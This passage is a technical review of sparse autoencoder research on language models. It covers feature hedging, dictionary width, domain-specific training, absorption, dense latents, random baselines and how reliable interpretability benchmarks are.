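A narrow SAE may also learn slightly wrong directions that shift as the dictionary widens. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features. The second feature occurred only with the first, in a fifth of cases. The latent's component along the second feature was about a quarter of its component along the first. Mixing the two features lowers the squared error because no other latent can represent the second. Features also mix when L0 is too low, but the cause there is too few active latents rather than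 too few latents in total.

To isolate hedging in Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on 250 million tokens. They then made a copy of each with 64 extra latents and trained both versions on the same additional 250 million tokens. If the original latents were hedging, they should lose their components along the new latents' directions in the wider copy. The team therefore measured how much the original latents' decoder directions differed between the two versions along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the difference along 64 random directions. The result was highest for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, the sizes a small run is likely to use, and was still above zero at 65,536.

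In one case, a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent responded to style sheets in HTML, and the existing latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", the attribute web pages use to link style sheets. Matryoshka SAEs are especially prone to hedging because their smallest groups act as very narrow SAEs. Giving those groups less weight in the loss improved several benchmark scores.

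### Stitching small and large dictionaries

To find out what a wider dictionary adds, Leask and colleagues trained eight ReLU SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304. Each SAE trained on 300 million tokens. They then moved latents from one SAE into another, which they call stitching. The first test added each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one, one at a time, and measured the change in squared error. Bussmann and Leask report the counts:

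| Highest similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE | Latents | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 879 | 281 | 598 |

They call the first group novel latents and the second reconstruction latents. Most reconstruction latents raise the error because the smaller SAE already represents what they add. If the smaller SAE perfectly reconstructs a feature of strength 1, adding a second copy raises the reconstructed strength to 2, which is an error of 1.

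One novel latent in the larger SAE fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest counterpart in the smaller SAE, at a similarity of 0.35, fires on words such as "suggest" and "note". When the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with an increase of only 0.29 for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE therefore seems to miss this information, not just represent it more coarsely.

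Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, closing about half the gap between the two SAEs. The reconstruction latents had to replace similar latents in the smaller SAE rather than be added to it. Most of these swaps raised the error but lowered L0, as one would expect if the larger SAE describes the same information with fewer active latents.

Differences between training runs explain little of this result. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a counterpart above 0.7 when they compared two SAEs of the same width, compared with 57% here. Agreement this high may be specific to ReLU SAEs, which are more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs. The 0.7 threshold is also specific to the SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained, because they set it at the point where adding latents began to raise the error. The threshold was 0.4 for two public Gemma 2 SAEs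 with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Bussmann and Leask also built combined dictionaries by collecting novel latents from SAEs of increasing width and retraining the decoder. One with 40,214 latents reconstructed better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304, but these combined dictionaries use far more latents per token. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for the ordinary SAE with 12,288, so the gain in reconstruction may come mostly from the higher L0.

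### Decomposing a dictionary's own directions

Some latents in the wider SAEs each resembled several latents in a narrower one, which suggested that they were combinations of those narrower-SAE latents. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE instead of on activations. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

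A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. As a test of these interpretations, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance.

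The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from such an SAE, and retraining the encoder, made reconstruction only slightly worse. The latents of a wide SAE are therefore partly combinations of latents found in a narrower one.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of that may be overfitting, since training made 2,000 passes over only 49,152 examples, but 55% is much more than chance would explain. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of another random direction. The unexplained 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

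Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width yields a canonical dictionary, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. The stitching results are strong evidence that the narrower dictionaries are incomplete. The evidence that latents are divisible is weaker, because the geometry of the decoder cannot rule out that the subject model uses "Einstein" as a single unit, even if its direction overlaps with those for "scientist" and "German". Low error and readable latents are not enough to show that one dictionary is the right one, since dictionaries of several widths can have both.

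Researchers who tested single-latent classifiers found that the best dictionary width varied from dataset to dataset. They recommend trying several widths and choosing one to suit the task.

### Training on a narrow domain

The training text determines which features occur often enough for an SAE to learn them. A term that is rare in web text may be common in medical text, so the same number of tokens of medical text contains many more examples of it.

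*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) argues for training on a single domain instead of making general dictionaries ever wider. It notes that Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, yet Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

Researchers at Parsed trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b, with widths from 16,384 to about a million. They used 195,000 clinical question-and-answer examples, mostly from medical exams, totaling about 50 million tokens. They kept the original JumpReLU learning rate and bandwidth, but with batches of 2,048, each run took about 24,000 steps.

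O'Neill and colleagues compared their clinical SAEs with the Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on broad text. The clinical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance at every L0 and recovered more of the loss. A linear map from the original activation predicted the SAE's error better for Gemma Scope, which suggests that its SAEs had missed more features that a dictionary could represent.

The clinical examples include latents for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, with F1 scores of 1.00 and 0.94 for how well a description predicts firing. The Gemma Scope examples include a latent for the word "often" and one for the articles "a" and "an", which score 0.98 and 0.94. The clinical latents are thus more useful for studying medicine, but these examples do not show that they are more precise.

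The clinical study used 49 million of its roughly 50 million tokens for training, which left little for a held-out test. Its conclusion that a domain SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature the domain requires also goes too far. When Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on about as many tokens of general text, fewer than half of the latents had strict matches in a longer run. The clinical study reports no such comparison, so the stability of its latents is unknown.

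Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, isolated the effect of the training text more cleanly. They trained two ReLU SAEs on the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one using web text and the other using chatbot conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens.

| Training text | Explained variance on conversations | Explained variance on web text |
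|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Web text | 75.4% | 80.8% |

Each SAE was better at reconstructing the kind of text it was trained on, and used fewer active latents to do so. Some of the clinical SAEs' advantage therefore comes from being tested on familiar text, which would help any SAE, and they would probably lose that part of it on other kinds of text.

The conversation SAE also represented the refusal direction better than the web-text SAE did. This direction, which is known to matter to the model, is the difference between the model's average activation on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Kissane and colleagues needed more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to approximate it better than a single latent from the conversation SAE did. They trained only one SAE on each dataset, so the exact number could change with the seed.

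*FaithfulSAE* (2025) warns that an SAE trained on text unfamiliar to the subject model may learn quirks of the dataset instead of features of the model, and proposes training on text that the model generates. A researcher with a small corpus could then produce as much text as the computing budget allows, but that text might not cover the domain of interest.

### Adding a small domain SAE to a general one

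A second SAE can cover a domain while leaving the general one unchanged. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, freeze a general SAE and train a small one on its errors. The small SAE receives the activation x but learns to output the general SAE's error, x − x̂. If its output is ê, the combined reconstruction is

x̂ + ê

A general BatchTopK SAE with k = 50 was trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, followed by a domain SAE with 1,024 latents and k = 5 for each of three domains. The table gives explained variance on each domain's text.

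| Domain | General SAE | With domain SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Russian text | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| United Nations debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |

On general text, the results changed by less than 1%. Retraining the whole SAE on the debates raised explained variance on that data to 85.0% but lowered it on general text from 71.9% to 51.5%.

Koriagin and colleagues also tried a simpler method, adding 1,024 new latents to the general SAE and training only those. This matched the separate SAE on the debates and did slightly better on chemistry, with a somewhat higher L0. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the old latents unchanged.

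The method still needs a lot of data, since each domain SAE trained on a billion tokens. With fewer than 100 million tokens, adding the domain SAE could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%, probably because its poorly trained latents fired where they should not have. A researcher with a small corpus should measure reconstruction on general text as well as on the domain.

### When a latent fails on new data

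A latent that detects a property in one dataset may miss it in another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues studied this for answerability, meaning whether the information available to the model is enough to answer a question. They used public Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents, at layers 20 and 31 of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model.

They searched for the latents that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions, using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions. They then tested them on four other datasets: similar passages with questions, yes/no questions, equations with or without an undefined variable, and questions about the age of a celebrity or an invented person.

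At layer 31, the best latents were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, compared with 90% for a linear probe, a classifier trained on the full activation. Several latents did well on the equations, a few on the similar passages and the celebrities, and all did badly on the yes/no questions. The probe was also unreliable outside SQuAD, especially on the celebrities, so this unreliability is not unique to SAEs. Combining up to five latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent elsewhere.

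Heindrich and colleagues then repeated the search on each dataset separately and found a latent with over 80% accuracy every time. Luck can't explain this, because even on the smallest dataset, with 484 examples, the best of 131,000 random classifiers would reach only about 60%. The dictionary therefore contained useful latents that the search on SQuAD had not picked.

That makes it a failure of the search, whereas the web-text SAE's poor account of refusal was a failure of the dictionary. Retraining can help with the second but is unnecessary for the first. Two tests with labels from the new dataset can tell them apart:

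| Linear probe on activations | Best single latent | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The original search picked the wrong latent |
| Works | Fails | The dictionary has no single latent for the property |
| Fails | Fails | The model may not represent the property as a direction at this layer |

The first row has a complication, because a latent that works on the celebrity questions might detect famous names, and one that works on the equations might detect undefined variables. The dictionary could then have a good latent for every dataset but none for answerability in general. Heindrich and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is partly responsible. It is safer to search with labelled examples from several datasets at once and keep another dataset for the final test.

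### What a pilot run can settle

Some settings carry over from small runs to larger ones. Templeton and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell roughly as a power law as the compute budget grew. They extrapolated this trend to their larger runs and tried a narrow range of values around the prediction.

A pilot can also reveal a high dead-latent rate caused by uncentred activations or a poor starting point. The pilot can be much shorter than the planned run but should use the same dictionary width, because wider dictionaries tend to have more dead latents. Measuring the share of latents that are dead before training takes only a forward pass.

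A pilot can find the sparsity coefficient that gives roughly the intended L0. Leask and colleagues used the same L1 coefficient for all eight GPT-2 SAEs, and L0 stayed between 35 and 44 while the width grew 128-fold. The best L0 may still differ between widths, so the pilot gives a range to test.

A pilot SAE's latents are better treated as hypotheses about the subject model's features than as a list of them, because a different width or training text could produce different latents. For each latent that matters, a researcher can take the held-out tokens on which it fires and see which latents fire there in a wider SAE. If one latent fires on nearly all of those tokens and few others, the original description probably still applies. If several latents each fire on some of them, the original latent has probably split, and its description needs testing again.

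## Judging whether a latent stands for one thing

A latent can reappear in every retrained SAE and still respond to several unrelated things, because all the runs may have learned the same mixture. Checking whether it has a single meaning requires a separate test, and most such tests start from the text that activates the latent.

### Human ratings and automated explanations

Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked five people to rate latents from 81 SAEs without knowing which design each came from. For each latent, a rater saw examples of both weak and strong firing and answered yes, maybe or no to whether it was mostly monosemantic. TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs received similar answers. The study collected 405 ratings, 135 per design, so it could only have detected large differences. If about half of each design's latents were rated yes, two designs would have to differ by roughly 12 percentage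 points to be distinguishable from sampling error.

A language model can rate far more latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had Google's Gemini Flash write an explanation of each latent from sequences that activate it, then use the explanation to predict the latent's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Across 154 SAEs, with 1,000 latents from each, scores varied much less between the three designs than between latents within a design. However, Gemini predicted activations on the same sequences it had used to write the explanation, so an explanation that fitted only those sequences could still score well.

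SAEBench avoids this by testing explanations on held-out text. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) follow its approach in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. One copy of GPT-4o-mini writes a description from up to 15 of the sequences that activate a latent most strongly. Another copy uses the description to predict whether the latent fires in each of 100 test sequences. The latent fires in 50 of them, at varying strengths, and the other 50 are random text. The score is the share of correct predictions, so chance is 0.5.

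### What the strongest examples hide

The test also needs to include weak activations, because a latent can be close to monosemantic when it fires strongly but polysemantic when it fires weakly. Bricken and colleagues found an Arabic-script latent with this pattern. 98% of its strong activations are on Arabic, so someone who reads 20 of them has a 67% chance of seeing nothing else. Among 20 of its weakest activations, only about five would be on Arabic.

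TopK sets many weak activations to zero, and Gao and colleagues credit it with making randomly chosen activations more monosemantic. But they still judged that a large fraction of the random activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, were not monosemantic enough. They expect better methods to help, as well as more latents and training tokens, which a small run does not have.

### Precision, recall and known features

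An explanation of a latent can be too broad or too narrow. Of the tokens where the explanation predicts firing, precision is the share where the latent does fire. Recall is the share of the latent's firings that the explanation predicts. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a unit fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an earlier automated method gave a high score to an overly broad explanation that covered every "stop".

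Suppose "stop" occurs 200 times in a million tokens, and 20 of those are in the two phrases. The broad explanation has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 10%. A test like the one with 100 sequences would barely reveal the low precision. If each sequence has 100 tokens, only about 2% of the random ones contain "stop", so the explanation would be right about 99% of the time. Adding near misses to the test, such as "stop" in other phrases, would expose the problem.

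Gao and colleagues measured precision with little compute by using short token patterns as explanations. For each of up to 16 activating examples, their method finds the shortest stretch of text that still activates the latent at half strength or more, then replaces any token that doesn't matter with a wildcard. It measures recall on another 16 examples. On GPT-2 small, explanations of TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU latents at similar sparsity, but slightly lower precision. This suggests that TopK latents have fewer stray activations, though such patterns can only describe latents that respond to specific wording.

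Gao and colleagues also checked whether SAEs contain latents for known features, using 61 yes/no tasks such as identifying a text's language. For each task, they fitted a separate classifier to each latent and kept the best result. TopK generally did better than ReLU. A good result shows that some latent detects the property in the task's dataset, but it could also fire on unrelated text elsewhere. The choice of tasks also depends on which features researchers consider natural.

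Another of their tests replaces each latent's true activation with the value its explanation predicts, decodes the result and measures how well GPT-2 then predicts text. A bad explanation therefore worsens GPT-2's predictions more if its latent matters more to the model. Wider and sparser dictionaries did better on this test.

### Latents that fire on a tenth of tokens

The few latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens are hard to explain from examples. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' SAEs, they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary but a larger share of the activations. If there were 78 of them, about eight or more would be active on an average token, in SAEs whose L0 was below 100.

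These dense latents could be a defect of training or a real property of the subject model. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. When they removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations, a new SAE trained on what remained learned far fewer dense latents. Dense latents still appeared when they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents, so their presence in a small run does not mean that training stopped too early.

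Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measure this with

sᵢ = largest value of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all other latents j

where eᵢ is latent i's encoder direction. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two near-duplicates would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues did not observe any.

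We would expect a pair of opposite latents if the subject model uses a direction on almost every token, since a TopK or JumpReLU SAE needs separate latents for the direction's positive and negative values. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives this for a simplified case, where the best SAE uses one latent for a variable that is usually absent and two opposite latents for one that is usually present. It also notes that the pairs disappear under AbsTopK, which allows negative activations.

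Sun and colleagues found several functions for dense latents. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others affect the model's output. One of these fires on 16% of tokens and mainly changes the probability of tokens beginning with R, which make up 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most. Removing the direction of a pair of other latents lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, making the model more certain. Someone who reads only the text on which these output latents fire would probably call them uninterpretable.

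Another group of latents seems to change meaning from one text to the next. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and asked a language model which latent's examples the generated text resembled. For the pairs that responded best, 2% to 5% of judgements were unclear when the examples came from the same document, and 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. The latents may mark whichever topic is current, although Sun and colleagues could not rule out that they mark a general property that people find hard to name.

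The retraining experiment is good evidence that density comes from the activations, but it does not show that every dense latent represents one property. Some follow the directions of greatest variance. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggested changing the loss to discourage dense latents, but this may also discard information that the model uses. A latent that fires on nearly every token is more suspicious, because uncentred activations can produce one.

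### Absorption

Absorption can make a latent look more reliable than it is. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that detect a token's first letter, because the right answer is easy to check. In a public SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S and detects them with an F1 of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", and latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead.

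Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe for "starts with S" to find out whether latent 1085 had taken over the general feature. Latent 1085's similarity to the probe direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the probe direction. Switching latent 1085 off sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the probe direction from latent 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

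They reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE learned each one correctly. When one feature occurred only together with a more common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs containing both, and the rarer feature's latent combined the directions of both features.

Absorption is measured on tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which no latent for the letter activates. Such a token counts as absorption if another latent has by far the largest effect on the model's answer and points at least slightly along the probe direction. The absorption rate is the number of tokens counted this way divided by the number that the probe correctly identifies as starting with the letter.

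Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma and fewer TopK and ReLU SAEs for other models. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. The true extent is probably greater, because the measure misses cases where several latents share the general feature or where the general feature's own latent fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, by which point the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

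No choice of L0 removed the problem. Sparser SAEs tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, and less sparse ones had the reverse. Reading a latent's activating examples can't reveal absorption, because the missing cases are the ones where the latent doesn't fire. Finding them requires examples labelled for the property, whether or not the latent fires on them.

### How well random baselines score

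Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE that had learned little could pass the usual tests. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 activations from Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens, and compared them with versions whose encoder or decoder directions stayed at their random starting values.

| Test and SAE type | Fully trained | Random encoder | Random decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
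| Explained variance, JumpReLU | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy with one latent, BatchTopK | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Causal editing, BatchTopK | 0.72–0.74 | 0.63 | 0.57–0.62 |

The causal editing test swaps latent activations to change one fact, such as the country a city is in, and checks that other facts stay the same.

The middle row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on single-latent classifiers. A latent's encoder determines when it fires, and the version with random decoder directions still has a trained encoder. Its score of 0.70 therefore shows that classification results hardly depend on the decoder. The random encoder's 0.65, against 0.50 for guessing, is harder to dismiss. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance.

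Automated explanations scored higher for trained encoders than for random ones. Fully trained BatchTopK latents averaged 0.90, while only about 30% of random-encoder latents scored above 0.7.

The strongest baseline let each decoder direction move only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting value. It scored 0.79 for explained variance and 0.88 for explanations, and matched or beat the trained SAE at causal editing. This baseline can still learn a good deal about the features, because a similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the nearest of 73,728 random directions has a similarity of about 0.09 with any given feature. Turning that direction 37 degrees towards the feature raises the similarity to about 0.67, close to the 0.7 often used as a threshold for matching latents.

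Korznikov and colleagues reasonably describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a rejection of SAEs. The results show that a score of 0.70 on such a test means little by itself, and that an SAE should be compared with a random-encoder version trained on the same data, which is feasible for a small run.

### Which benchmarks are reliable

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated the tests in SAEBench. For one check, he ran each test five times on the same public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the test's random seed. Scores from two single runs must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five scores before the difference is reliable.

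| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated explanations | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Classifiers with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

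By these thresholds, the 0.006 difference between the interpretability scores of Ghosh and colleagues' smallest and largest runs is well within the noise. Scores from automated explanations therefore could not distinguish the two runs, even though few of the small run's latents had strict matches in the large one.

Scores also vary between training seeds. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants: four measures of reconstruction, the 113-dataset classifiers with one or five latents, and the overall causal editing score. On many of the others, a different variant scored best for each seed.

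The two tests at the bottom of the table have more serious problems. Spurious correlation removal switches off the latents for an unwanted association such as gender. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work. When 500 latents were switched off, both scores fell as training progressed.

Chanin also ran tests on 35 SAEs trained on *SynthSAEBench* data, where the true features are known. When classifiers used 16 latents, their accuracy rose with the quality of the SAE's directions, with rank correlations of up to 0.87. Targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no correlation with quality at the test's standard setting. Spurious correlation removal gave a perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using either of these last two tests. That weakens a SAEBench comparison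 in which Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage at removing gender associations in Pythia-160M.

The audit partly counters the random-baseline results by showing that classification scores can track the quality of an SAE's directions. But the scores level off while the directions still differ from the true features. With classifiers that used 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, yet the average similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across these SAEs. Chanin could not check automated explanations this way because artificial features have no meaning to describe.

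### Controlling false discoveries

Searching a large dictionary for latents related to a property will turn up some that match by luck. If none of 32,768 latents were related to sentiment, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still pick out about 1,600. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents' activations. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals but no direct connection to the label.

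Enkhbayar took the 512 latents with the highest average activation from a public SAE for Pythia-70M and fitted one classifier to the originals and copies together, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Each latent's statistic is

W = |weight of the original| − |weight of its copy|

For a latent that adds nothing to the prediction, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. The method chooses the smallest threshold t for which

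(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This selected 129 latents, of which at most about 13 should be false discoveries on average.

The test doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75% are noise or spurious correlations. A latent can fail because another one already supplies the same information, or because 4,096 sentences were too few to detect its effect. A monosemantic latent can also fail because it has nothing to do with sentiment. Passing doesn't show that a latent is monosemantic either, since one that activates on both praise and French text could still help predict sentiment.

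The 10% error rate is also uncertain because Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, whereas SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The method is still a useful precaution for anyone choosing latents with labelled data, but this demonstration covers only one model, one task and one seed.

### When polysemantic latents survive training

Theory gives some conditions under which an SAE should recover the true features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE with no offsets or sparsity penalty, whose encoder and decoder share weights. In one example, a model stores three features in two dimensions. Feature 1 has a dimension to itself, while features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the other. If the three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, features 2 and 3 mostly cancel, and the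 activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the weakest feature appears to be the strongest.

All three of the SAE's directions are correct in this example, but the activation doesn't contain enough information to recover the true strengths, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce exactly the same vector. Cui and colleagues prove that this problem disappears as features become so sparse that almost no activation contains more than one. If the SAE has as many latents as there are features, the correct dictionary is then also the only optimal one. Language model activations probably contain dozens of features at once, so they are far from this sparse. As a partial remedy, Cui and colleagues give less weight in the loss to the dimensions that mix the most features.

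Chen and colleagues have a more encouraging result that allows several features to be active at once. Their method adjusts each latent's encoder offset during training so that the latent fires rarely but does not die. They prove that the method recovers every feature if activations are sparse sums of features with non-negative strengths and meet some further statistical conditions. The proof does not cover ordinary TopK or JumpReLU training, and nobody knows whether a language model's activations meet the conditions. In experiments on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, a variant of the method reconstructed activations as well as the best alternatives and learned more consistent latents than TopK.

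SAE training can achieve far less than theory allows. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on artificial activations built from 256 known features in 64 dimensions, with at most eight features present on average. The SAEs reconstructed new samples almost perfectly, but none recovered the full dictionary, which required matching every feature to a separate latent with a similarity of at least 0.95. Only 0.42% of all possible matches reached that threshold, and in a typical SAE the median feature's best match had a similarity between 0.47 and 0.73.

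Doubling the training time for one setting changed almost nothing. None of a further 3,300 SAEs, trained on small batches with a wider range of settings, achieved full recovery either, although a third of them had only 128 latents, too few to succeed.

The published activation rates help explain the failure. They imply that the first 200 SAEs used an average of 75 to 123 active latents per input, depending on the setting. This exceeds the data's 64 dimensions, so good reconstruction was easy and the SAEs were not sparse in any useful sense. TopK with k = 8 would have ruled out such solutions. The study therefore gives good reason not to judge an SAE by its reconstruction error, but it is weak evidence about TopK or JumpReLU.

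Korznikov and colleagues did test those designs on artificial data, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 present at once. The SAEs had the right width and target L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but found only three features with a similarity above 0.8, and JumpReLU did about as badly. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

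This advantage shrank when some features were much rarer than others, as they are in language. All the designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

The difficulty of this dataset may exaggerate the failure. If *a* features of strength 1 with random directions are active in *n* dimensions, the others add an error of about √(*a*/*n*) to the reading of any one feature. That error is 0.45 here and about 0.21 in *SynthSAEBench*, where BatchTopK and JumpReLU did much better. Which dataset is closer to a real language model depends on how many features are active at once in the model, which nobody has measured directly.
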